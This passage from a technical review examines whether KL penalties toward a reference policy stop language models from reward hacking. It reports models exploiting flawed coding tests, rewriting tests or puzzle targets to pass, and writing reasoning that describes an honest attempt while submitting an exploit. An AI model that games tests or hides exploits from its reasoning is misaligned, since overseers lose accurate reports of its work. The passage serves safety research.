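| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

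Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total limits, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty, although one might expect the lower average to keep behaviour closer to Mixtral's. The 20-nat agents in 512-token episodes also left replies empty more often than the 10-nat agents in 256-token episodes, even though both limits average about 0.04 nats per token. The researchers conclude that developers should watch total divergence instead of the per-token figure.

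*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares models trained to refuse harmful requests with counterparts without this training, and also finds that most of the KL divergence is in the first few tokens of the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to language models' tendency to continue as they have begun. Once a reply opens with the first words of a refusal, the model without refusal training would complete it in much the same way as the trained model.

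Useful learning can also produce a burst of divergence followed by a long stretch with little divergence, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of an exploit. In *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), a model trained on mathematics with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, barely differed from its starting point at more than 83% of token positions. For a model trained with GRPO, the figure was over 98%. The team measured these differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded measure related to KL. The differences were largest on average near the start of the answer, and replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gain in accuracy.

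### How far the experiment supports the theorem

The experiment supports part of the argument. Mixtral gave a simple, odd behaviour enough probability for an agent to adopt it, and continuing it added little to the KL divergence. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test their claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because they maximise reward. Silence is simple whether or not it maximises reward. The agents also went quiet at the start of an ordinary conversation, rather than waiting for an unprecedented event.

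The setup also made silence easy. Mixtral generated the student's lines at a very low temperature, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next token, so an established pattern of empty replies was unlikely to break. The agent was small, with a single trained layer that used Mixtral's internal activations to choose its words. A larger agent might find subtler strategies, or better conversations that also earn more reward.

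Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent moved further from people than from Mixtral. A policy within 10 nats of the reference can always do something that the reference does once in about 22,000 episodes. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That seems right for classrooms, but Mixtral was trained on a much wider range of text, which probably includes blank worksheets and broken transcripts with speaker labels and no words. Some of the probability it assigned to silence may reflect its training data rather than a failure to imitate that data.

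It is also uncertain whether real language models share the idealised imitator's weakness. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that there is no general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff induction and transformers, the networks behind most language models. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a good approximation loses little accuracy on average but can do much worse in environments with a small prior probability. A world in which programmers start maximising reward in 2030 is such an environment. A real model could predict programmers very well and still give that switch far less probability than the ideal imitator would, so making the switch would add more KL divergence.

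Even for the ideal imitator, the theorem proves only that a switching policy with low KL divergence exists. If the event never occurs in training, training never rewards the switch, so an agent would have to find it by planning or by generalising from other situations.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compares the paper's result to adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The commenter suggests checking that a transcript looks normal at several scales, from individual tokens to a short summary, where "the teacher ignored the student throughout" would stand out. But summarising the same reference policy's output would add no protection, because grouping transcripts by summary cannot increase the KL divergence. The idea could help if developers built a separate reference from summaries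 of real human conversations, in which silent teachers may be much rarer than in Mixtral's output.

### Total variation distance does worse

Cohen and colleagues ask whether another measure would avoid the problem, and consider total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of trajectories:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \max_{S}\,\big|\pi(S)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)\big| .$$

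Moving 5% of probability to an outcome adds 0.05 to the total variation distance from the reference, whether the outcome was common or impossible under the reference. An agent limited to a distance of 0.05 therefore does best by moving that 5% to whatever earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, an action becomes more likely than under the reference only if it maximises expected proxy reward. This is true even if the reference is the trusted person and not an imitator. A KL limit toward that person would be safer, because giving any probability to something the person never does would make the KL divergence infinite.

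Total variation has the advantage that a limit of 0.05 keeps the rate of any exploit within five percentage points of its rate under the reference policy, however long the run. By contrast, a KL limit of 14 nats lets the agent commit an exploit on every run even if the reference policy commits it only once in a million runs. An increase of up to five points might be acceptable for test tampering, but not for an outcome that must never happen.

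Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence would weaken the theorem considerably, because the same proof would bound the divergence for a 20-bit switch at about a million instead of 14 nats. But a chi-squared penalty would also suppress good behaviour that is equally rare.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the reference policy. They take it from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who describe an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely each action is. At every step it collects the programs that remain plausible given the data. A program qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the programs ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any program in this set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ gives it:

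$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h) = \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha}\nu(a\mid h).$$

Suppose two programs qualify. One assigns a 70% probability to a programmer opening a file and 30% to searching, while the other assigns 50% to each. The imitator opens a file with probability 50%, searches with probability 30%, and asks the human to choose in the remaining 20% of cases. If one program assigns test tampering a probability of 1% and the other assigns it zero, the imitator never tampers.

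If the program that correctly describes the human is in the set, no action can be more likely under the imitator than under the human. The log-ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log-ratio to the human for every action, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{human}).$$

Any policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. The coin example lacked this guarantee. An agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator will never do anything the person would never do, even after an unprecedented event. Programs that predict a switch may still be in the set, but they cannot raise the minimum.

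The guarantee depends on choosing $\alpha$ well. If the correct program starts with a weight of one in a million, $\alpha$ must be below one in a hundred million for the program to stay in the set forever with 99% probability. Developers would have to guess that starting weight. They would also have to assume that some program in the collection describes the human exactly, which *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* concedes is often unrealistic.

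A small $\alpha$ also lets in more programs, which disagree more often, so the agent asks for help more often. The 2021 paper proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so questions must become rarer, though they need not stop. In its simulated example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients from about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. Clients made requests in only about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of its decisions. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker. If all the models start with equal weight, it limits the sum of the cubes to about $10^{50}$, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway.

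Small disagreements between the plausible models add up over a long agent run. If the models share 99% of their probability at every token, the imitator has about a 0.004% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without asking for help. An agent that never asked would diverge from the imitator by at least 10 nats over those tokens, even before it learned anything. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent decline to act and hand the decision to a person, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to work alone.

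One LessWrong commenter objects that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do something people cannot do. Another replies that if past rewards are a good guide to reward in a new situation, past behaviour may be a good guide to normal behaviour there. The first commenter answers that rewards generalise further than behaviour does, since one could sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognising every step toward it as something a person might do. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They expect their approach to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not the best performance an agent could achieve.

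### Approximations and later work

No one has a practical version of the pessimistic imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might stand in for the set of plausible programs, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out an important explanation.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run on a computer. It draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the other models also assign it high probability. After a set number of rejections, $R$, it gives no output. The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are. But the method needs models whose output distributions overlap, and even harmless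 language models may overlap very little on long outputs. Kalai and colleagues tested it on synthetic distributions and image generation. They use it to choose outputs from models that are already trained, so it does not supply a reference policy for reinforcement learning.

Some need for human help seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe at some point. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can avoid catastrophe while the share of steps it spends asking approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn high reward, provided they can apply what they learn in one situation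 to similar ones.

The most direct follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the KL limit. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers a reward of $-L$ possible. After an unprecedented event, the agent cannot rule out that every later reward will be $-L$, for the same reason that the imitator could not rule out a switch by the programmers. If $L$ is large enough, this possibility lowers the agent's expected reward below a threshold, and a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause a simple kind of event. The agent still learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, and it needs the mentors less and less often.

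The required $L$ doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event, and the guarantee on how quickly the agent learns weakens at least with the square of $L$. The agent also avoids harmless new things as strongly as dangerous ones, so it may be unable to achieve results that none of its mentors can. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether developers could tune it for real tasks.

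## What experiments with exploitable coding tasks found

In the most direct test so far, language models learned to exploit coding tasks more slowly when trained with a KL penalty, but the penalty rarely stopped them. Models trained with it were also more likely to describe an honest attempt in their reasoning and then exploit the tests, which made their reasoning a worse guide to their behaviour. The penalty has worked better on tasks where a second model grades the answers.

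### Three known flaws and a range of penalties

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran the test. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to exploit coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. The KL penalty was a side question, but they trained the same models with several strengths of the penalty.

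The experiments used two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI (20 and 120 billion). The models wrote programs for competition problems, and a test script ran each program in an environment with three deliberate flaws, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. Passing earned 4 points, and putting the reasoning in the required format earned 1. The prompt included a detailed description of the flaws and an instruction not to use them.

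The main comparison tested regularization strengths $\beta$ of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to exploit the flaws at most of these values. In one run, the larger Olmo learned to exploit the flaws and then stopped, though perhaps only temporarily. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero and the model later relearned the exploits more robustly. The researchers could not explain this pattern.

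Golechha and colleagues also tried a $\beta$ of 0.1 on the larger Olmo, along with several descriptions of the flaws. The model learned to exploit the flaws sooner when $\beta$ was lower, and most consistently when $\beta$ was low and the descriptions were detailed. They discuss 0.1 only as part of this trend, so the sweep is evidence that a stronger penalty makes the model learn exploits more slowly and less reliably, but not that 0.1 is enough to prevent them.

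The formula for the tilted policy may explain why these strengths had so little effect. The training algorithm was DAPO with GRPO's penalty added, and it scales rewards as GRPO does, so once a model has learned the format, the scaled rewards for passing and failing answers differ by at least 2. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy's odds of exploiting rather than failing are therefore at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the reference policy's. If the reference policy exploits once in a thousand runs, exploiting remains less likely than failing only when $\beta$ is above about 0.3, and every strength tested was lower.

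The wording of the prompt also affected how soon the smaller Olmo learned to exploit the tasks. The researchers trained it at a $\beta$ of 0.02 with six versions of the prompt, which ranged from asking for exploits to forbidding them. It learned to exploit the tasks with all six, and did so soonest when the prompt asked for exploits.

The clearest failures to learn exploits occurred without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). When the researchers removed the descriptions of the flaws from the prompt and instead trained the models beforehand on documents about the flaws, neither GPT-OSS model learned to exploit them in either of its two runs.

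### Exploits return when honest work rarely pays

The choice of problems favoured exploits. Golechha and colleagues removed every problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on the first try, and in their follow-up experiments the models' honest success rate was below 2%. A KL penalty cannot correct this, because at best it preserves the reference policy's ratio of honest solutions to exploits, and here the reference policy produced almost no honest solutions.

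Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, measured how much the availability of reward for honest solutions matters. They gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, LeetCode problems with the loophole from Wong and colleagues' experiments, in which an answer can replace the function that tests it. From the first training steps, many answers replaced the function, but the replacements contained real checks, which the model's own solution failed. After about 10 steps, the models switched to honest attempts. After about 25, they went back to replacing the function, this time with versions that checked nothing. Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds.

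Wu and Tang tested what brought the exploits back by limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The exploits returned sooner under lower limits. On an easier set of problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems legitimately and never returned to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, returned to it.

Wu and Tang do not compare penalty strengths, and their printed training loss has no KL term. They report that both models often replaced the test function before training had changed them much. This suggests that a penalty toward the original model would have done little to prevent the replacements and would mainly have opposed the switch from real checks to empty ones.

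Wu and Tang got better results with a more targeted penalty. They found a direction in the models' internal activations associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the reward for answers that scored above average on it. In tests of the trained models with the loophole open, the exploit rate was 25% instead of 99.9% for Phi-4-mini, and 15% instead of 79% for Llama. With the loophole closed, Phi-4-mini solved 12% of problems instead of 1.2%. Unlike a KL penalty, this method can favour an honest solution over an exploit that the reference policy produces just as often.

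### Reasoning that describes an honest attempt

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers can read it to look for exploits. Golechha and colleagues noticed that the KL penalty could interfere with this monitoring. In two runs of the smaller Olmo that differed only in $\beta$, exploits became about equally common, but in the run with a $\beta$ of 0.02, the reasoning failed to match the answer much more often. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to keep the two consistent.

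UK AISI followed this up in June 2026 with *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning is unfaithful when it does not match the output, as when a model works on the problem in its reasoning and then submits an exploit. The team trained the larger Olmo with three random seeds, each with no penalty and with a $\beta$ of 0.02, and had a language model judge the reasoning. The models learned to exploit with and without the penalty, and in all three pairs the reasoning was less faithful with it. In a single pair of runs with Qwen 2.5 32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

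The proposed cause is that the KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. The reference policy rarely produces reasoning that plans an exploit, so the penalty discourages it. The reward would counteract this if the model needed to plan in order to find the exploit. But the same three exploits worked on every problem, so a model that has learned them can write one without planning it. The penalty then pushes the reasoning back toward ordinary problem-solving, while the reward continues to reinforce the exploit.

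At a $\beta$ of 0.02, the KL penalty made up only 2–3% of the training loss. The test reward strongly reinforces the exploit but does not depend on what the reasoning says, which would explain how such a weak penalty can change the reasoning without stopping the exploit.

UK AISI tried two remedies for unfaithful reasoning. Applying the KL penalty to the output but not the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Deducting half a point for unfaithful reasoning, when passing the tests earned 4 points, made the reasoning almost entirely faithful. The team is wary of the second remedy because a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming easier to monitor.

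The first remedy partly worked, which supports the proposed cause but leaves much of the effect unexplained. The team considered whether the models had memorised the exploits, but argued against this because Olmo learned the same exploits with faithful reasoning when there was no penalty. Earlier training may matter more for Qwen, which perhaps learned from so many correct solutions that it writes honest-looking reasoning by default.

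The way GRPO computes the penalty may also contribute. Suppose the reference policy openly plans an exploit in 1 run in 1,000, carries out half of those plans, and exploits without any plan in 1 run in 10,000. Five in six of its exploits then follow an open plan. The best policy under a penalty on the whole run would have the same proportion, because it keeps the reference's distribution among exploiting runs. GRPO's penalty works token by token. It discourages the plan for being unusual and does not offset this when the plan makes the exploit that follows less unusual. UK AISI did not test this explanation, which would require comparing the two ways of computing the penalty.

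The effect depends entirely on exploits that need no written planning. To see how common these are, the team tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could find exploits without reasoning first in several existing test environments with known flaws. They almost always could. When an exploit requires planning, UK AISI expects the reward to keep the plan in the text.

Reasoning can leave out exploits for other reasons too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems with flawed tests, then asked it directly how particular programs might pass. About a third of the understanding of exploits shown in its answers was missing from its ordinary reasoning. They report no KL coefficient and do not compare penalty strengths, so their result does not show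 whether a penalty played any part.

UK AISI also tested its trained models for misbehaviour outside coding. Those with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often as those without it, whether they were trained without a KL penalty or with both a penalty and a reward for faithfulness. The team suggests that a model that reasons about its exploits may generalise from them more than one that has only memorised them. If so, removing the KL penalty would make exploits easier to spot but make their wider effects worse.

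The March results are less clear on this point. The smaller Olmo misbehaved in 4.0% of test cases on average after training with no penalty and 4.3% after training with a $\beta$ of 0.02. Most of the misbehaviour came from two scenarios, one about disrupting a monitoring system and one about framing a colleague, so either scenario can strongly affect the difference between averages.

### Better results with fallible judges

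The evidence for regularization is stronger when the reward comes from a model that makes mistakes. Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with reference resets, which periodically replace the reference with the current policy, and with gradient regularization, which does not use a reference policy.

Gradient regularization penalises steepness. The gradient of the average reward $J$ measures how quickly that reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$. The method subtracts the gradient's squared length, weighted by a coefficient $\gamma$:

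$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2 .$$

If the true quality of answers changes smoothly but the judge gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy on a narrow peak of the reward produces many of these pairs, so Ackermann and colleagues steer training toward broader peaks. They compute the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small shift, and use the difference to correct the update.

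In one experiment, small Qwen models solved school mathematics problems, and another small model, which could see the correct answer, graded their solutions from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the models learned to confuse the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In a second experiment, models answered general chat requests, and a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences supplied the reward. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved correctly and, for chat, the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer.

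| Task and model size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | Not reported | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | Not reported | 67.8 |
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
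| Chat, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty worked best on the larger mathematics model, where training raised accuracy by 18 points with the penalty but destroyed nearly all of the model's ability without it. When a rule checked the final answer instead, the penalty did not help at either size, while gradient regularization still gave the highest accuracy at both (56.2% and 75.7%).

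Reference resets did best on summarising Reddit posts, where a larger reward model stood in for human judges. For four models, switching from a fixed reference to resets changed the share of summaries that the reward model preferred to human-written ones from 62% to 78%, 69% to 76%, 54% to 70%, and 83% to 82%. For the smallest Pythia model, which has one billion parameters, no value of $\beta$ with a fixed reference matched the resets. Resets loosen the tie to the original model, so these good results do not come from staying close to it.

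The KL penalty probably worked against exploits of the mathematics judge because the judge's mistakes involved strange text that the reference policy rarely produces. Exploits of a test script are often ordinary code, so the penalty may limit them less. Gradient regularization may also struggle with them. An exploit that works on every problem earns full reward however the rest of the program is written, which makes its reward peak broad. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a broad peak that is wrong, although they did not see this in their experiments.

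*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) tests an unusual KL penalty. A language model predicts the next token throughout the prompt as well as in its answer, and this method penalises only changes in its predictions for the prompt. On three exploitable tasks, exploit rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy was at least as good.

This penalty does not directly penalize exploits, since a policy could exploit in every answer and incur no penalty if its predictions for the prompt stayed unchanged. Its effect must therefore arise inside the network, which uses the same parameters to process the prompt and produce the answer. Two further experiments support this. In one, swapping the internal activations for the prompt between models could transfer exploiting behaviour or reduce it. In the other, adjusting activations in the prompt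 gave a better balance of accuracy and exploits than adjusting them in the answer. An ordinary KL penalty may likewise affect how a model represents its task, in addition to penalizing unusual answers.

### Why a penalty can delay an exploit that still pays

Consider a task where an exploit earns $R$ points more than anything else the model can do. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy exploits, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds, and $z_{\text{ref}}$ the log-odds under the reference policy. If the policy changes only how often it exploits, the gradient of the penalised objective with respect to $z$ is

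$$p(1-p)\,\big[R - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The bracketed term is the net benefit of exploiting slightly more often. It equals $R$ at the start of training because the policy matches the reference and the penalty is zero. It stays positive until the log-odds of exploiting have risen by $R/\beta$, at which point the policy equals the tilted policy.

The penalty also slows the rise in exploiting along the way. Suppose $R$ is 2 and the odds of exploiting have already grown a thousandfold, a rise of 6.9 in the log-odds. At that point, a $\beta$ of 0.1 removes about a third of the benefit, and a $\beta$ of 0.02 removes 7%. Early on, the factor $p(1-p)$ matters more than the penalty. It is about 0.001 for an exploit that occurs once in a thousand runs, compared with 0.25 for one that occurs in half of them, so rare exploits spread slowly at first with or without a penalty.

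Chance adds to the delay. A model learns about an exploit only when it happens to produce one. A batch of runs without the exploit gives no push toward it, while the penalty can still undo earlier changes that made it more likely. (Golechha and colleagues skip groups in which every run earns the same score, which removes some of this effect.)

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found that a KL penalty can undo useful changes. They taught a small model, with 85 million parameters, to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct result. Before reinforcement learning, the model got 49% of sums of two eight-digit numbers right. Most of its errors came at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy one more digit than it had been trained to copy. With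 a standard KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its initial level.

They changed the penalty so that it depends on how certain the reference policy is at each point:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)}\right].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference policy's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. The fraction is 1 when the reference policy is completely certain. With $k$ set to 150, a fraction of 0.87, roughly its value at the critical tokens, gives a weight of about one in a billion, which nearly removes the penalty there. With this weighting, the model kept its improvements at these tokens and became more accurate, although the error margins were wide.

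The arithmetic experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a coding task. Vassoyan and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 with a reward of 1, and if the two are on the usual scale, the best policy could raise the odds of a correct answer by only about 22%. That penalty left little incentive to improve, whereas in the UK AISI experiments exploits still earned far more reward than they lost to the penalty. The modified penalty would also help an exploit as much as a correct step wherever the reference policy is uncertain.

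Delaying an exploit still has some value because training ends. If a model produces an exploit once in a million answers and each training step uses 256 answers, the first one appears after about 3,900 steps on average, which is longer than many training runs. A penalty that keeps the exploit this rare could prevent the model from finding it during training, even though using it would increase reward by more than the penalty.

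The protection is weaker once a model has learned the exploit. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the prompts did not mention the flaws in the tests, and the model took about 164 training steps to reach a sustained exploit rate of 25%. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and eventually fell to 12%. At about step 180, when the exploit rate was 40%, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests, and its exploit rate dropped to 3%. Eighty steps later, they brought back the flawed tests, and the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps.

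The retrained model would make a poor reference policy, because a policy that always exploits can diverge by only about 3.5 nats from a model that exploits in 3% of its answers. Throughout the honest phase, the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before if asked directly, so its low exploit rate did not mean it had forgotten them.

A run without exploits is also only weak evidence that a penalty worked. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes trying to make Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learn exploits by training them on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of flaw. Some training used single answers, and some allowed a second attempt after feedback. The models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for them.

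EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to exploit one problem do not readily exploit others. After supervised training on 13 types of exploit, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used other types in fewer than 5% of cases unless asked to, compared with about 25% for the smaller GPT-OSS model. But in experiments by Wong and colleagues, a Qwen 3 model with only 4 billion parameters readily learned the single loophole. Whether one exploit works on every problem may matter more than the choice of model. An experiment on the KL penalty therefore needs a comparison run without the penalty, to separate its effect from those of the model and the loophole.

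### From one answer to a long run

Nearly all of these coding experiments grade a single program, so researchers can run a complete set of tests on each answer, count the exploits and repeat the experiment with several random seeds. The experiments are good evidence that a weak penalty does not reliably stop a model from learning an exploit that it can find and that earns much more reward than honest work. That conclusion should also apply to agents, because the formula for the tilted policy contains the reward, $\beta$ and the reference policy's exploit rate, but not the length of the run.

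Experiments with single programs provide much less evidence about how often a reference policy exploits over a long run, where the rate may be higher or lower than in a single answer. They also provide little evidence about discovery, since an agent repairing a large code repository may first have to find a flaw by reading files and trying commands. The prompts in the UK AISI experiments already described the flaws, so those experiments mostly measured whether a model would learn to use a known exploit, not how long it would take to find one.

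The effect on reasoning could also differ. An agent that has to investigate before it can exploit a task may need to write down what it finds, in which case the reward would reinforce an honest account. But it might write the plan only once and then carry it out over dozens of ordinary-looking tool calls. A monitor would have to catch that one passage, and a KL penalty on the reasoning would push the agent to omit the passage if it could carry out the exploit without writing it.

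The penalty on prompt tokens covers only a small part of what an agent reads. The agent also receives tool results throughout the run, and these can change how it represents its task. Developers could extend the penalty to tool results, since the agent does not write them either, but an experiment with three exploitable tasks does not establish that this would work over hundreds of steps.

A direct test for agents would use tasks that take many tool calls, vary $\beta$ over a range that includes values well above 0.1, and measure the reference policy's exploit rate before training. It would need to include some tasks that the reference policy can often solve honestly, because in theory the KL penalty is most likely to keep exploits rare on those tasks.

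## Whether a model trained on human writing is a safe reference

The KL divergence an exploit requires depends on how often the reference policy already commits it. A model trained on human writing rarely does things that no person would think of, but people cheat on tests and write about it, so ordinary cheating requires little divergence. Developers choose the reference and can make it cheat less by changing its training data. However, a modest reduction in cheating adds little to the required divergence, and researchers have hardly tested the improved models as references.

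### Knowing an exploit and using it

A model that can describe an exploit or carry it out on request may still almost never use it in ordinary work. This ability is separate from how often the model uses the exploit unprompted. Both are separate from how often it uses the exploit after something in the context suggests it, such as a code comment complaining that the tests are out of date.

Only the two rates affect the KL divergence. Write $c$ for the context in which the agent decides whether to exploit. The reference policy's overall rate for a given task is then

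$$q = \sum_c P_{\text{ref}}(c)\,P_{\text{ref}}(\text{exploit}\mid c).$$

This formula has no term for a model's knowledge of an exploit. That knowledge matters indirectly, because a model that has never encountered an exploit will produce it only by chance.

Suppose the reference tampers with the leap-year tests in 0.01% of ordinary runs. A policy that always tampers must then diverge from the reference by at least 9.2 nats. In a repository where a comment says the expected values are out of date, the reference tampers in 5% of runs, and always tampering requires only 3.0 nats. The comment comes from the environment, so it adds no divergence. The agent could write the same claim in its own reasoning, but if the reference does that in one run in a thousand, the claim adds 6.9 nats, for a total of 9.9. KL regularization with the same $\beta$ can therefore protect the same model much better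 in a tidy repository than in a neglected one.

EleutherAI measured models' knowledge of exploits separately from their use of them. After fine-tuning, its Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS models each found about 35% of unfamiliar types of exploit when the prompt asked for them, so the two would have scored the same on a test of knowledge. Without that request, the rates were about 25% for GPT-OSS and under 5% for Qwen. If these are rates per run, always exploiting requires a KL divergence of about 1.4 nats with GPT-OSS as the reference and at least 3.0 with Qwen.

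Golechha and colleagues deliberately taught Olmo and GPT-OSS models about the three flaws in their coding environment. They trained the models on about 70,000 generated documents that described the flaws, written as news articles, research papers and blog posts. The models then mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%. On coding tasks without hints, however, the trained models still used the exploits extremely rarely, compared with never for the original models.

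Both Olmo models then learned the exploits in reinforcement learning, but the GPT-OSS models did not. In another set of runs, a configuration mistake left the description of the flaws in the prompt as well, and all four models learned to exploit them. So lack of knowledge does not explain why the GPT-OSS models failed to learn the exploits. The difference may come from earlier training rather than model family, because the Olmo models started from checkpoints without any assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models started from OpenAI's finished releases.

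In the original Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that training on such documents did not by itself make their model misbehave in other situations. In the reproduction, such training did cause this misbehavior in the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS, before any reinforcement learning. The document runs used no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), so they do not test any of these models as a reference.

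### What a person would do when the tests keep failing

The hope that human-like behavior is safe is most plausible for strange exploits. Suppose a meaningless series of edits crashes the test runner in a way that counts as a pass, and a model of human programmers produces it once in a trillion runs. A policy that always used this exploit would have a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from that model. But the penalty would hardly matter, because at 256 runs per step, the exploit would appear about once in four billion training steps. If language-model agents seldom do anything truly bizarre, much of the reason is probably the model they start from, which would be the same without a penalty.

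Ordinary cheating is different, as *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The paper turns the arithmetic game Countdown into a coding task. The model receives one file with numbers and a target, and another with a test that checks the answer. It returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the puzzle or the test.

One puzzle asked for 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be reached with 83 − 96/6 − 10. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters tried three sums, wrote that "there might be an error in the problem statement", and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. A larger Qwen model tried several combinations, found none that worked, and rewrote the test to accept anything. A student might have written nearly every sentence in both attempts.

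A penalty for unusual text can do little about a passage like this. Suppose a reference policy fails to solve such a puzzle in half its runs, blames the puzzle in a tenth of those, and changes the target in a fifth of the runs where it blamed the puzzle. It then exploits in 1% of runs, so a policy that always exploits needs a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference. Once the agent has written that the puzzle must be wrong, always changing the target requires only 1.6 nats.

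Imitating people more accurately would not prevent exploits if those people sometimes cheat. Even the pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose is guaranteed only to avoid what the human it imitates never does. A reference policy trained on the work of a few careful programmers could make the KL penalty for test tampering very large, but a language model learns from code, and complaints about code, posted by a much wider range of people.

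### A few cheating examples in the supervised data

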